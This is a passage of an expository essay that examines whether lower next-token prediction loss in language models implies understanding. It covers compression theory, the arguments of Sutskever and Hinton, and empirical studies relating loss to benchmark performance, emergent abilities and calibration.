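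The best-known example comes from a conversation between Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after the launch of GPT-4. In the transcript, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. To predict the next word, a reader has to work out who did it. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands the text.

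Geoffrey Hinton, who taught Sutskever, went further, arguing that understanding is the only way to get really good at predicting the next word, so training a model to predict means "forcing it to understand" (quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*). OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes about intelligence instead of understanding in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He holds that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus.

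Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Text reflects the things it is about and the reasoning of the people who wrote it.
2. The best possible predictor of text has to model those things and that reasoning.
3. Real models with a low prediction loss come close enough to the best possible predictor.
4. To model these things is to understand them.

### Compression as intelligence

The mathematics behind the argument is older than language models. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program. It keeps the programs whose output begins with the text so far, x, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

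M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. To predict the next token, the predictor compares M for each possible continuation. Shorter programs get more weight, so its predictions depend most on simple explanations of the text.

Suppose that a program of K bits can calculate the true probabilities of the text, μ. Leaving out a small constant, Solomonoff's sum is then at least 2^(−K) × μ(x), and taking logarithms gives

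−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K ln 2

The left side is the ideal predictor's total loss on the text. However long the text is, this loss is at most K ln 2 nats higher than that of someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. If K is a billion bits and the text has ten trillion tokens, the excess is less than 0.0001 nats per token. The predictor gets this close without any information about the subject beyond the text, but no computer can run it, because it has to consider infinitely many programs.

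Around 2000, Marcus Hutter used Solomonoff's predictor to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In 2006 he launched a prize for compressing an extract of Wikipedia, because he believed that compressing text well requires intelligence. An entry's score also includes the size of the decompression program.

The digits of π show why compression might require more than surface statistics. stillthinking's *Connections in Math* (2026) compares a file of the first million digits with a file of a million rolls of a ten-sided die. In both, each digit appears about a tenth of the time, and both pass the usual tests for randomness. A predictor that relies on these frequencies has a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats per digit, on either file. A predictor that calculates π has a loss of zero on the first file and, unlike a stored copy of the file, can continue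 past the millionth digit. The essay adds that you can prove a file is compressible by compressing it, but you can never prove that a file is incompressible. Therefore, nobody can be sure that a model has found all the structure in its corpus.

Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI started out with a similar belief, that compressing data really well requires extracting all the "hidden secrets" in it. An early experiment encouraged the company. Its researchers trained a small network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Tracking this helps with prediction because a review that starts out negative will probably stay negative.

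Rafael Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors whose codes keep the same order as the texts they encode. Anyone with one can build the other, with an additive gap of at most 2 in the error. For compressors in general, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is probably an example, because nobody knows a quick way to recover the primes from the product. So a program might compress text well without providing a practical way to predict the next word. The theorem concerns only prediction and compression, so an argument from either of them to understanding still needs the four premises.

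### What text leaves out

Writers leave out most of what they know. People seldom mention that a cup has an inside, because readers already know it, and few cyclists could explain how they stay upright. If two states of the world would lead people to write exactly the same text, a predictor gains nothing by distinguishing them. The argument therefore covers only things that affect what people write.

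Sutskever replies that nearly everything makes some difference to what people write. In the conversation with Huang, he called text a projection of the world. He said that networks trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about colour slowly leaks into text. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn much about colour without eyes, whereas a network can train on trillions. He prefers to speak of an "exchange rate" between text and vision rather than call some things impossible to learn from text.

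The example supports him on how colours relate to one another, but it doesn't show that the network knows what red looks like, and perhaps no amount of text could teach it that. The gaps in text are a much smaller problem for program code or contract law, where people write down most of what matters.

Predicting a text can take more knowledge than writing it. A chemist may copy a melting point from an instrument without being able to explain it, but a model that predicted the number before reading it would have to know something the chemist did not. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, though he granted that it looks that way on the surface, and the melting point example is a good reason to agree with him. In an extreme case, a text gives the product of two huge primes and then the primes themselves,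 so a perfect predictor would have to factorise a number that the writer produced by multiplying.

### Mistakes and shortcuts

The best possible predictor gives each continuation a probability equal to how often it occurs in that context, even if the continuation is false. Suppose 40 percent of the school essays in a corpus wrongly explain summer by saying that the Earth is closer to the Sun. The best predictor would give this explanation a probability of about 40 percent in a typical school essay. Sutskever accepts this. He told Huang that a language model predicts how a random piece of internet text would continue, and that developers need to train it further to make it a truthful assistant.

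Predicting a writer's mistakes well may take more understanding than avoiding them. A teacher who can tell from two lines of an essay which wrong answer is coming usually knows both the right answer and how pupils go wrong. The best predictor would also have to recognise what sort of writer produced a text, because an astronomer and a pupil may begin with the same sentence and continue differently.

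Shortcuts are a more serious problem, and Sutskever's own example has one. A reader can work out the culprit from the clues or guess from experience of other detective novels. Novelists like to surprise readers, so a nephew with no alibi in chapter two is probably innocent, and a helpful doctor who keeps turning up is a more likely culprit. Both methods may lead to the same name, but a reader who used only the second would know something about how novelists write without understanding this murder.

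Perfect prediction does require something definite. Let s stand for a hidden fact, such as who did it. Then

p(next token | text) = Σ p(s | text) × p(next token | s, text)

where the sum runs over the possible values of s. Suppose the clues and the author's habits together make the doctor guilty with probability 0.8, the nephew 0.15 and the niece 0.05, and the next word is sure to be the culprit's name. A perfect predictor has to give the three names exactly these probabilities, and change them whenever a different clue would change the odds. But it needn't represent the suspects separately or reason from the clues. A table with the right probabilities for every possible novel would predict just as well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* applies the same point to training, arguing that the objective of predicting the next token tells us little about how a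 model achieves it.

One reply is that shortcuts eventually take up too much of a network's capacity. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), which gives the fullest version of the whole argument, uses arithmetic as an example. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it does better by memorising. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough data the general method lowers the loss using less capacity. The small network that learned modular addition switched from memorising to a general method in this way. However, prediction loss includes no penalty for size, so the pressure to find a general method comes from the network's size and training, and varies between models. The method that predicts best doesn't have to be the deepest one either. The orbit models that fitted ellipses predicted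 better than the ones that calculated Newton's forces.

Gelman bases his objection on his own experience of doing research. In meetings he often answers by association, when a colleague's problem reminds him of one he has thought about before. His answers can be useful even when his grasp of the problem is shallow. When he gets stuck or comes across an interesting idea, he has to "flip the switch" and reason carefully, which feels quite different. He thinks Hinton overlooked this difference. One of his readers pointed out that Hinton's argument depends entirely on the words "the only way", and offered the reverse argument that ChatGPT doesn't understand but is very good at autocomplete, so understanding is not the only way to be good at it. The reader admitted that the first premise was no better supported than Hinton's.

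In the comments, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter defended the standard view. He argued that a system must work out who did what to whom, and in what order, to give sensible answers or use pronouns, and that whatever it uses to keep track of these things is what people usually call a model of the world. He also cited Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by turning slow chains of reasoning into quick associations. On that theory, Gelman's shallow answers would depend on years of careful thought. This seems right about Gelman, but the careful thought behind a language model's good associations may have been done entirely by the people who wrote its training text.

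### One token in a thousand

Even if a perfect predictor had to understand everything it read, a real model could have a low loss and still miss the inferences that matter most. Two models could make the same predictions except on one token in 1,000, where the right answer depends on a difficult inference. If one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their losses on that token are 0.105 and 2.303 nats, a difference of 2.197. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.0022 nats per token.

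A third model can miss the inference and still have the lowest loss of all, if it is very slightly better at ordinary words.

| Model | Probability given to each of the 999 ordinary tokens | Probability given to the hard token | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the inference | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.6926 |
| Misses it | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.6948 |
| Misses it, but predicts ordinary words better | 0.502 | 0.1 | 0.6908 |

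Real text has many tokens of this kind. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that picked "he" or "she" at random would have a loss one bit higher than a model that always chose correctly. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, but any human reader would notice the mistake. Gwern estimates that rarer errors, such as describing a character as dead ten sentences after calling them alive, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Similarly, if the detective novel is 100,000 tokens long, a model that becomes certain of the culprit's name instead of choosing at random among three suspects lowers its average loss by about 0.00001 nats per token.

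Gwern uses the same arithmetic to defend the argument. Early in training, a network learns which letters are common, which lowers its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. The remaining gains come from learning about cause and effect, common sense and other people's motives. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest", so a small improvement at a low loss may represent a great deal of understanding.

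One can calculate how low the loss must be for this reply to guarantee anything. A model's distance from the floor is its average extra loss over all contexts, and the extra loss is never negative. In contexts that make up a share f of the text, the average extra loss is therefore at most the total distance divided by f. If the total distance is 0.0005 nats and the difficult inference comes up once in 1,000 tokens, the average extra loss on it is at most 0.5 nats. For an answer that the text makes certain, 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 61 percent, so the model must usually get it right. If the distance is 0.1 nats, the limit is 100 nats, and the model could give the right answer a probability of practically zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that a model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte on web text is at least 0.07 nats above the floor, which is more than a hundred times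 the 0.0005 nats in the first example.

A model that matched the average human loss would not necessarily understand the text either. Gwern puts human performance at close to 0.7 bits per character and asks how anyone could deny that a model with a lower loss truly understands. In Greene's test, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 0.60 bits per byte on news articles from 2026, but few people would say that it understands everything in the news. The comparison is rough, because estimates of human performance such as Shannon's come from other texts, without punctuation and with far less context. Gwern's actual condition is also stricter than matching an average, since the model must predict every string as well as a person does. A model that met this condition would have to handle the rare inferences too, but we could not tell from its average loss whether it did.

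It is also uncertain whether rare inferences make up most of the remaining loss. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) supports the idea that they might, since it attributes the steady fall of loss with scale to ever rarer features in natural data, whose frequencies follow a power law. How much the rarer features contribute depends on how many there are. If learning a feature that matters once in 100 tokens lowers the loss by 0.022 nats, learning one that matters once in 1,000 tokens might lower it by 0.0022. The rarer features would then lower the loss as much in total as the common ones if there were ten times as many of them, but only a fifth as much if there were twice as many.

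Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that models with a lower loss may seem so much better because they predict each word more reliably. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. If every step has to succeed, a 1,000-step process works 37 percent of the time when each step is 99.9 percent reliable, and 90 percent of the time when each is 99.99 percent reliable. A model could improve this much without making any inference it could not make before. Models probably become more reliable and gain new inferences at the same time, and the average loss does not separate the two.

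### Whether modelling is understanding

Suppose a model does represent the suspects and their movements, and uses this representation to predict the culprit's name. People who think understanding is grasping connections would probably say the model understands. Bender and Koller would disagree, because the model, like their octopus, has learned only from the form of the text.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* puts the objection in terms of compression, since any efficient compressor will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. A variable that rises whenever a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge need not be about the bridge in the way that a person's concept is. Some philosophers therefore also require that the variable help cause the model's behaviour on the subject, and that the model use it in a way that explains the model's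 success. Steering experiments and edits to the Othello board provide evidence for these conditions, but a low loss doesn't.

Unlike a mere correlation, a concept can also be applied wrongly. Dimitri Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training makes such errors possible because it keeps the internal states that help the model, which gives those states a function, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. If a state has the function of representing the bridge, the model makes an error when it activates that state for a lighthouse. A critic could answer that training selects states for predicting text, so their function may be to track what people write about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. The two differ only where people have written something false or left something out, which is rare for a famous bridge but common for poorly understood subjects.

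Hinton responds that people are no different. In remarks reported by R&D World, he said he built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology. He regards today's large models as the best available account of how people understand language, and points out that researchers who tried to explain it with symbolic rules never got their systems to work. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever made the argument more cautiously. He suggested that if artificial neurons are not very different from biological ones, a large network that guesses the next word really well may not be very different from a person speaking.

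If they are right, someone who denies that models understand would also have to deny that people do. But both replies depend on a claim about brains that a low prediction loss cannot establish, since very different mechanisms can predict equally well. The failure of symbolic rules as a technology is also weak evidence about how people understand, because a third explanation could be correct.

### Forced to understand, or only inclined to

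Hinton's word "forcing" is defensible only for perfect prediction. A model with loss exactly at the floor would respond correctly to every fact that affects what people write, however rarely it mattered. For subjects that people write about fully, that would satisfy most ability-based accounts of understanding, though not accounts that require contact with the world. But nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor or say exactly where the floor is. The calculation for rare tokens also shows that a model can be fairly close to the floor and still lack the inference in question. This strong version of the argument therefore implies very little about any existing model.

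A weaker version of the argument applies to existing models. When modelling a subject is the easiest remaining way to lower the loss, training tends to produce a model of that subject. This is an empirical claim, and the sentiment unit, the Othello board and the random-walk taxi model's map all support it. The two taxi models trained on shortest routes are evidence that this doesn't always happen.

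Gwern also came to accept the argument because of evidence. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls it "logically impeccable" but compares it to a magic trick, because learning to reason might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large networks. GPT-3's abilities overcame these doubts. Gwern still could not say which new abilities a further fall in loss would bring, and didn't know of anyone who could. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who similarly said of the loss curve Pachocki published that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands contract law therefore still has to test it on contract law.

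## How closely prediction loss tracks performance on tasks

Researchers would like to know whether models with a lower prediction loss understand more. They have no accepted measure of understanding, so they compare the loss with benchmark scores, which are also only a proxy. A close match would be useful, because measuring loss takes much less compute than running a dozen benchmarks, but it wouldn't show that either one measures understanding. A better predictor is also better at exploiting clues such as the word "not", and could score higher for that reason alone. A poor match would be hard to interpret too, because the benchmark might be flawed.

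### Thirty-one public models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 base models with 1.3 billion to 72 billion parameters, from nine organisations. They measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They then compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They call the average benchmark score a "surrogate" for intelligence, by which they mean the ability to complete tasks.

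The correlation between average loss per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all the models lay exactly on a falling line. Loss therefore accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in scores. Scores were typically 3.1 percentage points off the fitted line. If those errors are independent, the scores of two models with the same loss would typically differ by about 4 points, which is a lot when developers are choosing between closely matched models.

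The correlation also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. For MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, it was −0.89 with loss on web pages and −0.93 with loss on textbooks, which are more like the test's questions. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and loss on web pages, and between general-knowledge scores and loss on code.

Alibaba's Qwen models did better on the mathematics benchmarks than their loss predicted. They also gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in the questions, a sign that the questions were in their training data. Huang and colleagues left these models out when they fitted the line for mathematics. That seems reasonable, but the correlation for mathematics then describes only models that nobody suspected of contamination. DeepSeek's coding models also did better than their loss predicted, but the researchers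 found no sign of contamination in them. They guessed that the company had trained the models on private data similar to the tests.

Huang and colleagues overstate the relationship when they call it a "universal principle". Their models varied widely in size, and large models usually beat small ones on both loss and task performance, so a strong correlation was likely even if loss was a poor guide to differences between models of similar quality. They also studied only well-trained models and acknowledged that the linear relationship might not hold for models that had yet to acquire the abilities being tested.

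### Holding the training text fixed

The link is closer when all the models learn from the same text. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 for trivia questions. It was weaker for MMLU (−0.90) and for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems (−0.87).

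Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, also varied the design of the network. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from Llama, a transformer, and others from Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at each earlier token. For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two were related by a curve of the form

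loss on answers = K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are estimated floors, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the model's size, its context length or most training settings had almost no effect on this curve, and changing the architecture or the tokenizer had little. Changing the training text shifted it a great deal. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

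| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (a mixture, without copyrighted text) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

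The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 predicted general text equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model was much better at predicting correct answers. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest loss on general text but were worse at predicting correct answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text differed by at most 0.16 on answers. But the Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu was slightly better than its Mamba counterpart on general text and slightly worse on answers.

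A model's loss on correct answers can fall without the model becoming able to answer the questions. One of the Mamba models followed the curve closely on a set of difficult science questions, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe a "perplexity–capability correspondence", in which models trained on the same data and with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities. They tested it on two versions of the transformer that rescale their activations at different points. On several easy tasks, both versions followed the same trend of accuracy against loss.

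Loss also seems to track task performance when the training text changes in some ways. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied what developers can do when they run out of new text. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on parts of one corpus, some with a single pass through the text, some with repeated passes, and some with added paraphrases that another model had written in formats such as tables and lists of questions. Task performance plotted against loss fell on a single curve for all three methods.

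This is good evidence that, within one corpus, it matters little how a model reached its loss. But the models were small, and their accuracy on GSM8K and other hard benchmarks was close to chance. For those benchmarks, Qin and colleagues measured in bits per byte how well the models predicted the correct answer. Half of their comparison is therefore between two kinds of prediction loss.

Other experiments have found exceptions even when the training text was the same. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, in one pair of training runs, a standard transformer had a slightly lower training loss than a new design called Keel, but Keel did better on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the penalty on large weights during pretraining, and the penalty that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best performance on tasks. Average loss doesn't measure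 how a network makes its predictions, so some exceptions like these are to be expected.

### Tasks without a regular trend

Developers also want to test small, cheap models to forecast what a large one will be able to do. This is harder than comparing models with the same loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent), following a nearly straight line once the loss was suitably rescaled. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

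The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison. One set of models had trained on C4 and another on RedPajama, a mixture that includes program code. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher for a given loss when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher for a given loss when they measured it on program code. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. The order probably reversed because the RedPajama models had learned to predict code, which lowered their loss on code without helping much with CoQA.

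Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clear line in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend across a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one set of tasks and models, and a different set could give a very different figure. Its definition of irregular also includes tasks where scores jump late, although those scores may still depend on loss.

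### Giving some tokens more weight

A prediction loss counts every token equally, but some tokens reveal much more about an ability than others. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that models with the same loss could have different scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They replaced the ordinary average with a weighted one:

weighted loss = (1/number of characters) × Σ w(token) × (−ln q(token))

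A weight w can change which model ranks higher. In the earlier example with one hard token in 1,000, counting that token twice is enough to put the model that made the inference ahead of the one that was slightly better at ordinary words.

The weights can be learned instead of chosen by hand. Ge and colleagues added a small scoring layer to a language model and trained that layer to find weights that predicted benchmark scores well. They fitted the method to smaller models and tested it on larger ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

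| Benchmark | Error using ordinary loss | Error using weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| BBH | 24.1 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| HellaSwag | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Ordinary loss did slightly better on HellaSwag, perhaps because the task there is to pick the sentence that most plausibly comes next, which is close to ordinary prediction. On BBH, the layer gave high weights to tokens that take reasoning to predict. One of the texts, for example, describes several people swapping coloured balls and shows how to work out who ends up with which. The losses on individual tokens evidently contain information about reasoning that is lost in the average.

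These results probably make ordinary loss look worse than it is. Many of the models were chat versions, which Huang and colleagues had excluded because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. The method can't replace benchmarks, because finding the weights requires benchmark scores. But Ge and colleagues showed that the weights can carry over to new models. They trained two series of their own models on different mixtures of text, used one series to help choose the weights, and predicted the other's scores to within about one percentage point.

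### How a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump

Suppose the answer to a question is 20 tokens long and only a perfect answer counts. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token, in nats | Average number right out of 20 | Chance of a perfect answer |
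|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the first row and the third, the loss falls by two-thirds, but the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero. A further fall of less than 0.1 nats then raises that chance from 12 to 82 percent. If someone tested the model on 100 questions when its per-token accuracy was 0.70, it would probably score zero, and they might conclude that it had made no progress.

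The effect is less extreme in real answers, because some tokens are much easier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most errors occur at a few key tokens and that the other tokens follow almost automatically. If only four of the 20 tokens are in doubt, an accuracy of 0.90 on each of those four gives a 66 percent chance of a perfect answer. The score then rises much more gradually.

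This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extending the trend from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the answers. Quanta Magazine describes one example, addition, in which performance improved gradually as models grew when the researchers gave credit for each correct digit instead of only for a perfect answer.

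However, partial credit is not always a better measure of the ability. If the correct sum is 8,586, an answer of 3,586 has three of the four digits right but is 5,000 too low, an error that would be unacceptable on an invoice.

Some abrupt changes also remain when researchers use smoother scores. In Du and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually rather than jumping. The same pattern appeared when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a score that registers even slight progress. The multiple-choice format does not seem to be the cause, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to their corpus and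 tokenizer.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports loss thresholds for recall in much simpler models. In its experiment, larger models learned to recall earlier material after fewer training examples than smaller ones did, but all except the smallest acquired one form of this ability at about the same loss.

Averages over training runs can also hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with a similar title to Wei and colleagues' paper, discusses evidence that training the same model from different random starting points can produce two clusters of scores. Some runs acquire the ability and others don't, so the average may rise smoothly as models grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites abrupt changes in continuous scores and in internal representations, and concludes that the choice of score explains some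 but not all reported jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. In the small network that learned modular addition, for example, the rule formed gradually before the score on unseen sums rose sharply. But their explanation only partly solves the forecasting problem. To predict a jump, a developer would have to measure the loss on correct answers to the relevant questions, not just the average loss on a general corpus.

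### When the link holds

The irregular tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho describe are compatible with a correspondence between perplexity and capability. Du and colleagues' models with a loss above 2.2 all scored at chance on MMLU, so nobody could have used those scores to predict how well the best models would do. Yet models of different sizes that reached the same loss below 2.2 had similar scores. Lourie and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a developer who keeps the training text fixed can use loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do.

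For loss to track task performance, the most important condition is therefore that the models learned from the same text, or at least from versions of the same corpus. When the training texts differ, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, loss can still separate strong models from weak ones, but it is unreliable for ranking models of similar ability. The text used for scoring should also resemble the task, and the models should be base models. The benchmark must be neither too hard nor too easy, since scores at chance or near the maximum cannot reflect differences in loss. Contamination can also break the link by raising a model's score without improving its predictions of new text.

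The controlled evidence comes mostly from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest model Du and colleagues studied had 32 billion. The main condition is also hard to meet outside a controlled experiment, because developers often change the training text to improve a model. AI companies seldom publish exactly what text they used, so outsiders comparing two companies' models usually cannot tell whether a difference in loss predicts task performance as it did in these studies.

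## How models with equal loss can differ in ability

Two models trained on the same text can have the same prediction loss and still differ in what they can do. The loss is an average over tokens, so it doesn't show whether a model's errors come from wrong answers or misplaced confidence, or fall on the tokens that matter most. It also measures the base model before any further training, whereas developers usually want to know how good the model will be afterward.

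### Confidence and correctness

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) use a simple case to show how confidence affects the loss. A model answers yes-or-no questions. It always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ, which leaves γ for the other answer. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, then

loss = −a × ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) × ln γ

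A model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.916 = 0.63. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 4.605 = 0.93. The second model is more accurate, but its loss is 4.6 nats on each mistake, so anyone choosing between them by loss would pick the first.

The same formula gives every combination of accuracy and confidence that produces a given loss. Veličković and colleagues plot these combinations as "iso-perplexity curves". The table lists points on the curve that passes through the model with 70 percent accuracy.

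| Confidence | Accuracy that gives a loss of 0.63 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 70.0% |
| 70% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 76.0% |
| 99% | 86.5% |
| 99.9% | 90.9% |

The original model was underconfident, so a model with 70 percent confidence can have the same loss while being 2.5 percentage points less accurate. A model with 99 percent confidence has to be 16.5 points more accurate to match the original's loss. A completely confident model has to be right every time, because a single mistake means it gave the correct answer a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

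Whether this is a fault in the measure is debatable. For any given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which is what a strictly proper score should reward. Someone who relies on a model's probabilities, for example to decide whether a medical test is worth doing, has good reason to avoid the overconfident model, but someone who uses only a model's most probable answer should choose the more accurate model.

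This kind of overconfidence is also easy to correct by raising the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing their order. Raising it from 1 to about 3.3 would lower the second model's confidence from 99 to 80 percent and its loss from 0.93 to 0.50, without changing which questions it gets right.

To see whether real networks behave like this, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer on parity, which means telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so loss predicted the score well. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with a higher loss tended to do better. The checkpoint that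 scored best on these long strings had one of the highest losses on them and was among the most confident.

The researchers chose parity because it is an unusual task. Its rule is simple, but transformers are known to have trouble extending it to longer strings. The experiment doesn't show how often loss is misleading on ordinary text, but it suggests that loss is less trustworthy when the test material is unlike the training text, since a model can remain very confident on such material while making many more mistakes.

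### Rare errors in long texts

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a transformer that reliably copies one long string must miscopy others, and that these errors have almost no effect on its loss. The model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, then must repeat the string.

The theorem applies to transformers that read from left to right and encode each token's position in a way that meets a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do. The model must always output its most probable symbol and never give any symbol a probability of zero. It must also be able to correctly copy the beginning of some infinite string, at any length, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin.

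The proof relies on a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues. In such a transformer, changing a small enough share of the input hardly changes the output probabilities, provided that the last symbol stays the same. In a long enough string, one bit is a small enough share. So if someone flips one bit, the model still gives every bit of the original string a probability above one half, and it writes out the original string with the flipped bit wrong. That error adds a limited amount to the total loss, which becomes negligible when divided by the length of the string.

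Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives each original bit a probability of 0.999, whether or not one bit has been flipped. Its average loss on the original string is 0.0010 nats per bit. On the altered string, the loss on the flipped bit is 6.9 nats, which raises the average to 0.0079. With 100,000 bits, the average would be 0.00100 for the original string and 0.00107 for the altered one.

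The earlier example of one hard token in 1,000 showed that an average can hide a failure. The theorem shows that failures of this kind are unavoidable in such a transformer. They are also hard to remove by training, because the loss on a miscopied string is close to zero, so training on that string barely changes the weights. But the theorem doesn't imply that the failures are common. Flipping any one bit of a 1,000-bit string gives 1,000 strings that the model will miscopy, a tiny share of the 2^1000 possible strings.

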